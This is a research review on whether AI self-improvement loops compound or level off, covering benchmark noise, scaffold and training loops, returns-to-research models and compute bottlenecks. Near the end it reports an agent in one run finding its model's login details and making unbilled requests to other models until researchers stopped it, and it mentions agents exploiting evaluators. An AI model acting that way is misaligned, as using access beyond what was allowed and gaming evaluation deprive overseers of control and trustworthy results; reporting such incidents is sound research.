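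Picking the right candidate is difficult because the conversations vary so much. When Sah and colleagues ran the same starting version 12 times, 63% of the tasks produced both successes and failures. For candidates written by four other models, the original search scores correlated at only 0.14 with fresh scores on the search tasks. Scoring each task 12 times instead of three raised the average gain of the chosen candidates from 8.5 to 9.2 points, but the best affordable candidates averaged 11.7. The researchers suggest that adding new search tasks may help more than repeating the same ones.

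Their results also show that a single run can mislead. Measure-then-revise gained between 6.7 and 15.9 points in its six runs, while three of the six runs with the other method changed the score by between −2.6 and 1.5 points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the methods, based on variation between runs, is −0.6 to 13.0 points. If the averages and spreads are right, comparing one run of each method would put the worse method ahead about one time in five.

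### Effects on the decay curve

These errors change the shape of a decay curve in different directions:

| Error | How the measured decline compares with the true one |
|---|---|
| Lucky scores count as improvements | Too gentle, because false gains continue after real ones stop |
| A lucky best score blocks real improvements | Too steep |
| The agent exploits the evaluator | Too gentle, sometimes with large late jumps |
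| The true score falls while the measured score rises | Too gentle, and in the wrong direction |
| A cost limit or poor selection loses good candidates | Too steep |

False improvements can easily outnumber real ones late in a noisy run. If a loop stopped making real progress at iteration 30, and every later candidate were exactly as good as the best so far, luck alone would add nearly six false improvements by iteration 500. That is twice as many improvements as a 1/t law predicts for those iterations. Real loops would have fewer, because many candidates are invalid or worse than the best.

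Noise makes late improvements look too large, since a candidate is more likely to become the new best when its score is too high. The early gains are much larger than the noise, so it hardly affects them. On the speed-based tasks in *Frontier-Eng*, the size of gains may therefore decline more steeply than measured. The simulators that give identical scores each time don't have this problem, although agents can still fit their designs to the fixed test cases.

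### How to check a late gain

The most basic check is to repeat the whole run several times with different seeds. Sah and colleagues cite an audit which found that only 22% of studies of recursive self-improvement examined several independent runs of the full loop.

The final version also needs testing on cases that played no part in the search. Hiding the test cases isn't enough if the agent receives a score on them after every attempt, as the fluid-flow example shows. The hidden cases also become part of the search if the people running the loop test ten final versions on them and keep the best.

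The last step is to measure the starting and final versions again under the same conditions. Only the new measurements should count, because the final version was chosen partly for its earlier scores, which are therefore likely to be too high.

Rechecking takes more measurements as gains shrink, and a gain half as large takes four times as many to detect. If the kth improvement is 1/k as large as the first, confirming the seventh takes 49 times as many measurements as confirming the first.

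## When the loop changes the agent itself

In the runs behind the 1/t and 1/k fits, the same agent wrote every candidate. A loop that rewrites the agent's scaffold or retrains its model changes the agent that makes the next proposal. If the change makes the agent better at finding improvements, gains could last longer than in a loop that only improves the work. Most studies of such loops stop after a few rounds because each round is expensive to score.

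### Rewriting the scaffold

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues point out that the Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 system, rewrites its own scaffold while its model stays fixed. Researchers usually judge such a loop by how much the agent's score rises over several rounds. But each round gives the agent another attempt at the same tasks, and extra attempts would raise the score even with the original scaffold.

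Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, separated the two effects by giving every method five attempts at each task. They used Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 jobs at a computer's command line, and three models: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. These are the averages when the methods could use the results of each task's tests:

| Method | What changes between attempts | Tasks solved in at least one of five attempts |
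|---|---|---|
| Sequential refinement | The agent sees a summary of its last attempt | 87.1% |
| Separate scaffold for each task | The agent rewrites the scaffold for that task | 85.6% |
| Parallel sampling | Nothing | 82.0% |
| Shared scaffold | The agent rewrites one scaffold for all tasks | 79.0% |

Rewriting a shared scaffold did worse than trying five times. On single attempts, a better measure of the new scaffold, it succeeded 69.7% of the time, compared with 67.6% for the original. Even this small gain may be luck, because the original scaffold's own score with GPT-5.4 mini was 59.4% in one of the study's experiments and 56.9% in another. When the agent had no test results to learn from, rewriting lowered GPT-5.4's score from 75.3% to 69.7%.

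An equal-budget comparison is a strict test of a scaffold, because people can reuse a good one. A gain of two points on every future task could eventually outweigh the resources used to find it. But Wang and colleagues also found that the gains carried over only weakly to tasks the search had not used.

Long games gave the opposite result. With the same budget, an agent that rewrote the scaffold for each game scored 80% higher than sequential refinement on the ARC-AGI-3 games and 11% higher on the *EdgeBench* games. The researchers suggest that games suit this method because they are hard, work in unfamiliar ways and give detailed feedback. Changing the scaffold may therefore help only when there is more room for improvement than Terminal-Bench offered.

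#### A second round of optimisation

Few studies check whether a scaffold that has already improved can improve again. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi, 2026) tested three optimisation methods over two rounds each. All three started from the same GPT-5.5 agent and had the same budget. The first round used an initial set of hard Terminal-Bench tasks, and the second added new ones, for a total of 22. Each agent attempted every task twice, so the maximum is 44 successes.

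| Method | Before | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA | 25 | 24 | 32 |
| Meta Harness | 25 | 30 | 26 |
| RELAI-VCL | 25 | 32 | 34 |

GEPA wrote lessons about individual tasks into the agent's prompt, which grew from 5 lines to 103 and then to 195. The lessons helped on the first round's tasks but not on the new ones. RELAI-VCL rejects any change that breaks a task the agent could already solve. Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi, whose company makes RELAI-VCL, conclude that gains compounded only with this kind of check.

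The experiment is too small to show that a check against lost abilities makes gains compound, though the check is a sensible safeguard. RELAI-VCL's second round added two successes in 44 attempts, which could easily be chance. GEPA added eight in its second round, the largest gain of any method in either round, although this was also its first chance to work on the new tasks.

#### Longer runs

Larger budgets have helped in some cases. In *Evo-Bench* (2026), the models Qwen3.7-Max and GLM-5.2 each rewrote a scaffold with budgets of 10, 15 and 20 iterations, which took 24, 36 and 48 hours. Both models' overall scores rose with each increase in budget. On a separate validation measure, Qwen3.7-Max improved steadily, while GLM-5.2 improved sharply up to 15 iterations and then levelled off.

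Claude Opus 5's gains levelled off much sooner in *RSIGym* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026). With a budget of $500, it revised an existing scaffold for a smaller model whose weights stayed fixed. The smaller model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 rose from 30.3% to 40.8%. Most of the gain came with the first rewrite, which made the agent continue after its output was cut off, keep background services running and check its work before finishing. Later versions scored about the same. The largest gain also tended to come first in *Frontier-Eng*, with early structural rewrites.

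In other *RSIGym* runs, the agent could change both the scaffold and the model's training. Scores were higher with a $1,000 budget than with $500 in three of four cases, but two of the gains were under three percentage points. In the fourth case, Opus 5 spent almost twice as much with the larger budget and scored six points lower. Each result comes from a single run, so these differences are weak evidence about the effect of budget.

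#### Improving the method of improvement

A loop can also revise the procedure that produces its improvements. *Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this with skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts that an agent can load when a task seems to need them. One agent writes skills for particular tasks by following a "meta-skill" that explains how to write and test them. The agent also uses the meta-skill to revise the meta-skill itself.

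The pass rate on a selection of tasks rose with the number of candidate skills the agent could try. It was 12.5% without a skill, 47.5% with one candidate, and 82.5% with eight. The first candidate added 35 points, and the next seven added another 35 in total, or five each on average. These figures overstate the gain on a typical task, because the researchers chose tasks where a budget of four candidates had already helped substantially. The meta-skill stayed the same throughout, so the test didn't measure whether gains last longer when the method of improvement changes.

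A separate comparison does test that change on all 83 tasks. The pass rate was 55.9% with the original meta-skill and 60.7% with the revised one. The revised version had a stricter standard of evidence, under which a fix counted only if the agent made progress on the specific failure the fix was meant to address. The pass rate rose 24 points in mathematics, which has only five tasks, and fell in three of the eight subject areas. This is reasonable evidence that a loop can improve its own method, but we can't tell from one comparison whether the next revision would bring as large a gain.

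### Retraining the model

Retraining can change what the model does on its first attempt, which might give a loop more room to improve than a new scaffold does. *ClawLoop* (Yang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) ran three rounds of retraining on the model Qwen3.6-27B. In each round, the model wrote 1,024 practice tasks, attempted each one eight times and trained on the results. It then examined its remaining failures to decide what to practise next. Each round started from the previous round's model and took 2,375 GPU hours.

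| Benchmark | Before | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| SkillsBench | 46.3 | 57.2 |
| Claw-Eval-Live | 69.3 | 76.9 |
| ClawGym-Bench | 67.6 | 68.4 |

Scores on Claw-Eval-Live and ClawGym-Bench levelled off at around the third round, while scores on SkillsBench kept rising with further rounds. On ClawGym-Bench, the model had hardly improved before levelling off.

Yang and colleagues suggest that the loop slowed because too few practice tasks were of useful difficulty. Their reinforcement-learning method compares several attempts at the same task, so it learns nothing from a task the model always solves or always fails. They kept only tasks the model solved between one and five times in eight attempts. That left 672 tasks in the first round, 469 in the second and 567 in the third. The second round had the fewest because the loop had made the tasks too hard too quickly.

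A shortage of useful tasks doesn't explain the whole pattern, though it could slow training. The third round had more usable tasks than the second, yet scores on two benchmarks levelled off at around that point, while SkillsBench scores kept rising with the same practice tasks. Yang and colleagues point out that SkillsBench covers more subject areas, which may have left the model with more to learn. Adding new kinds of practice tasks as well as adjusting their difficulty would help separate these explanations.

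#### Why self-training can level off below 100%

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula*, explain how even a loop that feeds on its own success can stop early. They study a simple form of retraining. In each round, the model answers n questions, a checker keeps the correct answers, and the model trains on those. If x is the model's accuracy before the round, then its accuracy afterwards is very likely to be at least

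F(x) = 1 − γ − b/√x,

leaving out a small correction. Here γ allows for questions on which the model does much worse than its average, and b is proportional to 1/√n. A more accurate model has more correct answers to train on, which makes the term b/√x smaller and raises the guarantee for the next round.

If γ is 0.05, b is 0.2 and the model starts at 50% accuracy, the guaranteed accuracy rises to 66.7% after one round, then to 70.5%, 71.2% and 71.3%, where it almost stops. The gains decline exponentially, and after the first few rounds each is about a sixth as large as the one before. Asking four times as many questions per round would halve b and raise the stopping point to about 84%. A model that starts below about 5% accuracy has no guarantee of improving, because it produces too few correct answers.

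The formula gives a minimum, so a real model may do better, but some of the theory's predictions held in tests. Over three rounds, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems fell by 4.1 points with 600 questions per round and rose by 3.2 points with 2,400.

Harder questions can help a model that already handles the easy ones well. Liu and colleagues proved that moving from easy to hard questions gives a better guarantee than a constant mixture, provided that the difficulty rises in moderate steps, each round has enough questions, and the model starts with some ability.

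They also tested this on ten kinds of mathematics problems, chosen from those where training order made a noticeable difference. Shifting partially from easy to hard questions matched or beat the constant mixture on nine of the ten, by up to 11.6 points. Training only on easy questions, then only on medium, then only on hard did worse than the mixture on four. Shifting toward harder questions can therefore raise the result after three rounds, but these tests don't show whether it prolongs the gains.

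#### Agents that design the training

An agent can also retrain another model. *RSIBench-Data* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on designing training data for a fixed base model, using six benchmarks. Each of the 24 runs had up to 16 hours and $500 for training and running the model. The median run made 4.5 valid attempts and spent only about $63 on them, so most runs stopped long before the money ran out. Each attempt retrained the base model from scratch, so progress could carry over only through what the agent learned from earlier attempts.

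A later attempt beat the first in 14 of the 24 runs. If attempts were independent draws, we would expect that in about three-quarters of runs of this length. The results therefore give no sign that feedback made the typical later attempt better. In one run, however, Claude Sonnet 5 stayed below 15% on a set of competition mathematics problems for eight attempts and then jumped to 55%.

*RSIBench-Data* also reports that 18 of the 23 runs that continued after their best attempt ended below it. This follows largely from how the runs were counted, since the last attempt in these runs could only match the best score or fall short. Only one of the 24 runs first reached its best score on its last attempt, while independent draws would give about five. That gap may not reflect a decline, because the agents chose when to stop. If they tended to continue after a success and give up after a failure,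 a poor last attempt would be likely even without a decline.

Two small experiments came closer to a model improving itself. In a run for *RSIBench-Data*, Kimi K2.6 designed training for a copy of itself. The share of software tasks the copy solved rose from 8% to 22% over the evaluated attempts, but the original model solved 33%. The best attempt used one short example and a training step so small that it should have changed almost nothing, so luck or a difference in how the trained versions ran may explain part of the 11-point gap.

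In the other experiment, from *RSIGym*, Qwen3.8-27B retrained itself and improved from 58% to 75% on a sample of six tasks. On all 37 tasks, it scored 56.3%, compared with 56.7% before training. Choosing the best version by its score on six tasks probably favoured one that had scored well by chance.

More training did not reliably help in the other *RSIGym* runs either. In eight of ten comparisons with the same scaffold and tasks, the more heavily trained version did worse, although most differences were small. In one of the other runs, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash first produced a model that made malformed requests to its tools. A later version, trained on 227 example runs, used the tools more reliably and scored 60% on a sample of software tasks, compared with 34% for the untrained model. Training can therefore help a great deal, at least when the agent finds out what went wrong in its earlier versions.

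#### Changing how models learn

Unlike better data, which improves one model, a better training method can improve every model later trained with it. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark also connected with Einsia AI, tested whether agents can find such methods. Each agent had four hours and one advanced chip to improve the training algorithm in a research project. The researchers then ran the new code from the beginning for up to 12 hours and scored the result on a scale where the project's original algorithm gets 0.1 and a perfect result gets 1.

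Across ten projects and 29 combinations of model and settings, the average was 0.166. More than 40% of attempts did worse than the original algorithm. Of the 263 submissions that the researchers could classify, 141 kept the learning method and changed things like the length of training or the learning rate. Those averaged 0.126, while submissions that changed the learning method averaged 0.226.

Greater reasoning effort raised the share of agents that changed the method from 8% at the lowest setting to 64% at the highest, and the average score rose from 0.094 to 0.196. Stronger models also changed the method more often, so the difference in scores may partly reflect ability. Each agent made only one submission per project, so the results don't show how gains change from round to round. They suggest that many agents spend their time on minor adjustments when larger changes are available.

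### The ceiling of the test and the ceiling of the agent

When a score levels off, either the test or the agent may have reached its limit. A test with a maximum score forces gains to shrink regardless of how good the agent becomes. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues express this as a theorem. Let V₀ be the starting score, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let ηₜ be the gain in round t, which is always positive. Since the score can never exceed 1,

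η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … ≤ 1 − V₀.

An endless series of positive gains can have a finite total only if the gains shrink towards zero. For example, an agent that starts at 60% can gain five points at most eight times. The theorem doesn't determine when the decline begins or how fast it is. It would hold even for an agent whose ability grew forever, because its score still couldn't exceed 100%.

An agent's ceiling is the best result it could reach on a test that always left room for improvement. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues assume that a model's weights set this limit. If so, a better scaffold could bring the agent closer to the limit, but only a change to the model could raise it. The assumption is plausible, since no set of tools makes a very weak model do everything a strong one can. But nobody has measured the limit for any model, and it may be far above what current scaffolds achieve.

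The same researchers' experiment on revising code shows how easily a test's design can produce a decline in gains. Claude Sonnet had four rounds to fix each of 55 software bugs, with no change to its weights or scaffold. The average gain per round fell from 15.6 points to 6.8 and then to 2.9. But Sonnet fixed more than 85% of the bugs, and a fixed bug adds no gain in later rounds. The remaining bugs were also the hardest. We therefore can't tell how much of the decline came from the agent.

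Measuring the share of remaining errors that each round removes gives a fairer picture near the top of a test. These are two of the three-round results from Liu and colleagues:

| Model and test | Accuracy before and after each round | Share of remaining errors removed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, DeepMind Mathematics | 85.1%, 86.7%, 90.9%, 92.8% | 10%, 32%, 21% |
| Qwen3-32B, GSM8K | 38.6%, 41.5%, 43.1%, 43.8% | 4.7%, 2.8%, 1.2% |

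Qwen3-8B gained only 1.9 points in its last round, but it removed a fifth of its remaining errors, twice the share it removed in its first round. Qwen3-32B slowed both in points gained and in the share of errors removed while more than half of the GSM8K problems were still unsolved, so the test's maximum score can't explain its slowdown. The limit must come from the model or from this way of training it, and the theory above suggests that more questions per round might raise it.

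Some tests also have a maximum that nobody can reach. In *AI4AI-Bench*, a perfect score on one language task would require predicting every word with complete certainty, so a low score doesn't show how much improvement is still possible. On another of its tasks, several agents reached the maximum by replacing reinforcement learning with training on the best moves in a game, so any further improvement to their methods would not raise their scores.

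Scores without a fixed maximum avoid part of the problem. Tao and colleagues also had agents write faster programs for graphics chips, and scored the programs by their speedup. Their system reached an average speedup of 1.62, compared with 1.02 for an agent without a skill. They reported only the final result, but measuring the speedup after each round could show whether gains were shrinking. Hardware would eventually limit the speedup, but agents would probably reach that limit later than they would reach a perfect score on a hundred-question test.

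A decline is also weak evidence that the agent has run out of possible improvements. In 401 AI-assisted software development sessions, the amount of code changed tended to fall from one saved version to the next. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues found a similar decline in 9,395 sessions by human programmers before AI tools existed. People often make large changes first and then polish the result, even when more large changes are possible.

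### What a fair test of compounding would hold equal

None of these studies has enough rounds to fit a power law. *ClawLoop*'s largest gain was 10.9 points over three rounds, on SkillsBench. The third round would have contributed about 2.0 of those points if gains fell as 1/k, and about 1.6 if each gain were half the one before. Chance could easily move the score by more than this 0.4-point difference.

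More rounds would help, but a rising score would still not show that improvement compounds, because an agent can become better at its tasks without becoming better at improving agents. To test whether it has become better at improving agents, researchers could save the agent after each round and give every saved version the same new improvement job, with the same budget, starting point and hidden test. The job would need to leave enough room for improvement. If later versions achieved larger gains, the loop would have improved the agent's ability to improve things. *RSIGym* leaves this open because it measured the improved systems on benchmarks but did not have them conduct the next round of research.

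The two versions of the meta-skill in *Skill∞* came closest to this test, because both did the same job of writing skills. Revising the meta-skill used about as many tokens as writing 11 task skills. Spread over 83 tasks, this added about 13% to the tokens used for each. A fully equal comparison would let the original meta-skill use that extra 13% too. It would also repeat the revision several times to plot the gain from each one.

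A separate control should give the original agent the same total budget for plain repeated attempts, because Wang, Zhu and colleagues found that repeated attempts did better than a shared scaffold that had been rewritten several times. As in any check on a late gain, the hidden test must not be used to choose the best version.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose an experiment to find out whether a scaffold can keep extending what a fixed model can do. They have not run it. It would compare four versions of the same agent:

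- one with no tools;
- one that can run tests;
- one that can also search code;
- one that can write new tools and keep them for later rounds.

Every version would complete every round on the same tasks, even after solving them. The researchers would record the gain in each round and the share of tasks that the agent solves at least once in many attempts. If the agent can only make better use of the same abilities, that share should level off at about the same point for all four versions. If new tools let the agent solve tasks it couldn't solve before, the share should level off higher for the versions with more tools. For the version that writes its own tools, the share might keep rising during the run.

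Researchers also have to enforce equal budgets. In one *RSIGym* run, Claude Opus 5 found the login details for its own model and tested whether it could use them to reach other models without being charged. It made 15 successful requests before the researchers stopped the run and excluded it from the results. The requests were worth about six cents, but in a longer run the agent could have used the same route to get far more computing than its rivals.

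## What the decline implies for open-ended progress

Gains become rarer and smaller in most of the improvement loops that researchers have followed for long enough. That pattern suggests that AI working on AI will also level off. Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. Within an improvement loop, gains become rarer and smaller as the run continues.
2. They keep shrinking for as long as the loop runs.
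3. They keep shrinking even when the model, the task or the evaluator changes.
4. AI that does AI research is running a loop of this kind.
5. A small gain in score brings only a small benefit.

The conclusion is that AI that improves AI will soon stop making progress that matters.

The evidence that gains shrink within a run is strong. Whether they shrink forever is less certain, since nobody has followed a loop far enough to tell whether the curve has a ceiling. The weakest premise is that the decline continues after a change of model, task or evaluator, because none of these changed in the runs behind the 1/t and 1/k laws. AI companies, however, replace their models every few months and use each new one to help build the next.

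### How a better model restarts the curve

The opposing argument dates from 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity could design even better machines, because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. Salvaggio (2026) quotes Good at the start of *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a critical essay on AI companies' current claims. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic describes a current version of the argument, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor, but adds that this has not happened yet and is not inevitable.

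The record model predicts how a better AI model would change a decay curve. When a run has reached iteration 500, the next candidate has a 0.2% chance of setting a new best. If scores follow a normal distribution, switching to a model whose average candidate is one standard deviation better raises that chance to almost 3%, about what it was at iteration 36. Over the next 500 iterations, the new model would make about three improvements on average, compared with 0.7 for the old one.

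In METR's NanoGPT test, Claude Opus 4.8 found real speedups from the same starting point where GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had found none. The older models' failure therefore didn't mean that the task had no speedups left to find.

The effect of a restart is temporary, however. In the example, the chance of an improvement falls back to about 0.2% after the new model's first 500 iterations. Lasting progress would take a series of better models, which a self-improving loop would have to supply itself.

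Suppose an agent tries to make itself faster, and its first improvement doubles its speed. Under both decay laws, it would need about 10⁴³ iterations to become 36 times as fast. That speedup would shorten the wait by a factor of 36 at most, which is negligible against 10⁴³ iterations. If both laws hold, a loop would therefore have to produce better candidates to escape the decline, because producing the same ones faster wouldn't be enough.

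### The returns parameter r

Economists who study research combine feedback and diminishing returns into a single number called r, which Eth and Davidson explain in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). For AI, r is the number of times software doubles each time the total research effort so far doubles. "Software" here means everything except hardware, including algorithms, training data and scaffolds. It doubles when the same chips can do twice as much useful AI work, as if they were running twice as many copies.

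Their example starts with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two AI researchers. Later doublings need more papers because the easy ideas come first, and the question is how many more.

| Doubling | AI researchers | Papers needed, if each doubling takes 3 times as many | Months | Papers needed, if each takes 1.5 times as many | Months |
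|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2nd | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3rd | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| 4th | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

Ideas get harder to find in both cases. When the number of papers needed triples each time, r is about 0.63 and progress slows. When it grows by half, r is about 1.7 and progress speeds up. The dividing line is r = 1, where the number of papers needed doubles each time and every doubling takes two months. In the accelerating case, all the doublings together take no more than eight months, however many there are. That would mean infinite progress in eight months, so the model must break down before then.

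Each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes 30 days, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress slows, but software still improves about 32-fold in ten months. If r is instead 3, the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

#### What a decay curve reveals about r

A 1/t decline doesn't show whether r is above or below 1. If r is constant, the level of software S grows in proportion to Rʳ, where R is the total research effort so far. One more unit of research then raises S by a fraction

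r/R.

The percentage gain from each unit of effort falls as 1/R for every value of r, including 0.5, where AI-driven progress would slow down, and 3, where it would explode. The value of r changes only the height of the curve.

The decline in the size of improvements weakens the case for acceleration more than the decline in their frequency does. Suppose the chance of an improvement falls as 1/t and the size of the kth improvement, on a logarithmic scale, falls as 1/k. Then r falls roughly as a/k, where a is the natural logarithm of the factor gained by the first improvement. Even if the first improvement made AI researchers ten times as productive (a = 2.3), r would drop below 1 by the third. An AI research programme that followed both laws would therefore slow down.

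So the argument from decay depends mainly on the 1/k law, the less secure of the two because it depends on how Einsia AI rescaled the improvements. People's gains on the NanoGPT speedrun did not follow this law. Their average percentage gain per record stayed about the same for more than a year.

### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before AI takes over the research, by comparing the growth in human effort with the growth in software efficiency. Erdil and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI did this in 2024, using the number of researchers in a field as a measure of effort. Forethought lists Epoch AI's central estimates:

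| Field | r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, efficiency in use of data | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |

The estimates are rough. For image recognition, the 5th to 95th percentile range is 0.8 to 2.4, which includes both slowing and accelerating progress.

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) start from the figure for image recognition and adjust it step by step for a future in which AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips.

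| Reason for the adjustment | r after it |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Scaffolds, fine-tuning and prompting add further gains | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments no longer grows | 3 |
| Larger machines no longer open up new kinds of algorithm | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

The last adjustment reflects work by Bloom and colleagues (2020) and others on how ideas get harder to find. Returns diminish more steeply in most fields than they have in software, so returns in software may also come to diminish more steeply.

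The median of 1.2 is close to the dividing line of 1.0, and changing one uncertain assumption can move it there. Davidson and Houlden multiply by 2 to allow for more capable models, a compromise between 1.7 from small machine-learning experiments and 2.5 from studies of human productivity. The final estimate would be almost exactly 1.0 if they used 1.7 and about 1.5 if they used 2.5. They use a range of 0.4 to 3.6 and say they don't put much faith in the specific numbers.

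#### The initial jump matters more than the acceleration

Davidson and Houlden also simulate what would happen next. They assume that full automation at first makes software progress 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8, and that r then falls to zero as software reaches its limits. They estimate about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would.

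Most of the speed comes from the initial jump. The full formula multiplies each doubling time by 2^(p(1/r − 1)), where p is below 1 because researchers working in parallel partly duplicate one another's work and because research also needs computing power. With every parameter at its median, p is about 0.3 and the first doubling takes about 11 days. The pace peaks after seven doublings, when it is only about 15% faster than at the start. Software doubles about 24 times in the first year, compared with four times a year recently.

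If r started at 0.7 instead, the pace would slow from the start, but software would still double about 13 times in that year. Whether r exceeds 1 therefore matters less in the first year than the dispute over it suggests. It matters much more in the years after that.

### Whether computing power becomes the bottleneck

AI research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments run on chips. If a company had a million AI researchers but no additional chips, most of the researchers might spend their time waiting for results. This is the main objection to an acceleration driven by software alone.

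Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, enough research labour can make up for a shortage of computing power for experiments. If it is below 1, the scarcer input limits how fast progress can be. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* illustrates the limit with a case where σ is about 0.83. With computing power fixed, ten times as much research labour makes progress 2.8 times as fast, and 900 times as much makes it about 10 times as fast. No amount of labour can make it more than 32 times as fast.

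The model behind Davidson and Houlden's simulation sets σ to exactly 1. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated σ from the behaviour of four AI companies between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period. If computing can replace researchers, the companies should have bought more computing per researcher, and they did. The resulting estimate is σ = 2.58, which makes a software explosion possible.

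Their other model measures computing power by the number of experiments it allows at close to the size of the company's largest models. Those models grew so quickly that one such experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even as computing became cheaper. This gives an estimate of σ = −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

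The same data thus support opposite conclusions, and they consist of only 27 observations, one per company per year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company always spent a third as much computing power on research as on training, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. In the model based on large experiments, this amounts to assuming the number of possible experiments never changed. They warn that this estimate in particular could be badly wrong.

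If σ is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to become easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, because human researchers could then have produced an explosion without AI.

#### Can researchers make do with smaller experiments?

Forethought replies that better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments over time. AI researchers could also catch bugs before an experiment starts and stop it as soon as the result is clear. And small experiments can stand in for large ones, as when OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power.

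The reply works only if experiments can stay small. Better software also lets a company train a more powerful model on the same chips. If researchers have to test their ideas at close to that model's scale, the experiments grow as fast as the savings, so the number they can run doesn't change. Whitfill and Wu assume this in their model of large experiments. The dispute therefore depends on whether results from small models hold for large ones. Sometimes they do, as with GPT-4, but nobody knows how often they would for the kinds of ideas AI researchers would produce.

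Training time could also slow the loop. The most powerful models take months to train, so a new idea can't improve the next AI researcher until that training ends. But companies could use some of their software gains to train faster. If training became 30 times as efficient, they could cut training time to a third and use the remaining tenfold gain to build a stronger model. Forethought concludes that retraining would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it.

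Wu (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calculates the strength of the whole feedback loop by multiplying the elasticities of its steps. Each elasticity is the percentage change in one step caused by a 1% change in the step before. For example, if 1% better AI raises effective research effort by 0.5%, and 1% more effort makes AI 1.2% better, the product is 0.6, so each round of feedback is weaker than the last. A rough calculation with existing data suggests that real loops are not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration but are getting stronger. Wu also warns that AI may get better at the benchmarks used in AI research without improving as much at other valuable work.

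### Trends across model generations

If changing the model restarts the curve, successive models should gain more from the same amount of work. ByteDance's researchers tested this for *EdgeBench* by measuring how many points each model gained in two hours on 18 tasks. They chose these tasks because all the models scored about seven points on their first attempt, which makes it easier to separate what a model learns during a run from what it knew beforehand.

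That gain grew about eightfold in 221 days, from GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026. A line fitted to the leading models gives a doubling time of about three months. Newer models also turned a larger share of their submissions into new best scores, so more frequent submissions don't explain the trend.

Newer models still show diminishing returns. On the full benchmark, the two strongest models slowed down at least as early in their runs as the other three. A better model seems to raise the whole curve without making it flatten much later. The doubling also cannot continue for long on this scale, because a gain of 10 points could double only three times without exceeding the maximum score of 100.

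#### A sudden fall in pretraining loss

A second set of data covers pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text. The model's loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published the losses of OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of the 13 models since GPT-3.5. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

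The timing is consistent with AI having begun to speed up AI research, but it can also be explained without any feedback from AI. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) notes that OpenAI reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years. In this account, the company then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated human research at once and used chips it had previously been unable to exploit. That would produce a slow decline followed by a sudden drop. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but considers it the default explanation unless another proves better. The steep part of the curve also covers less than a year.

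Loss leaves out a large part of recent progress, so it can stay roughly flat while models improve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. For example, Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of general capability.

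Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked at capabilities directly and found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures. It attributes the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. This may be another restart, in which a new method produced gains that the old one could not.

#### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

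All of these trends have several causes. AI companies have been adding chips, data and staff while their models improved, and exponential progress is easy to achieve when the inputs also grow exponentially. If r were only 0.5, software would still double every year as long as total research effort quadrupled every year. Rapid progress from one model to the next can therefore happen despite steep diminishing returns, and none of these trends isolates the effect of AI alone improving AI.

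According to Salvaggio, METR found in a November 2026 assessment that Anthropic had made about two years' worth of progress on benchmarks in one year, and estimated that AI assistance accounted for 80% of the acceleration. That would be about 0.8 of the extra year. METR stressed that the figure is very uncertain. Outsiders can't check it properly because Anthropic commissioned the report and redacted the most useful evidence.

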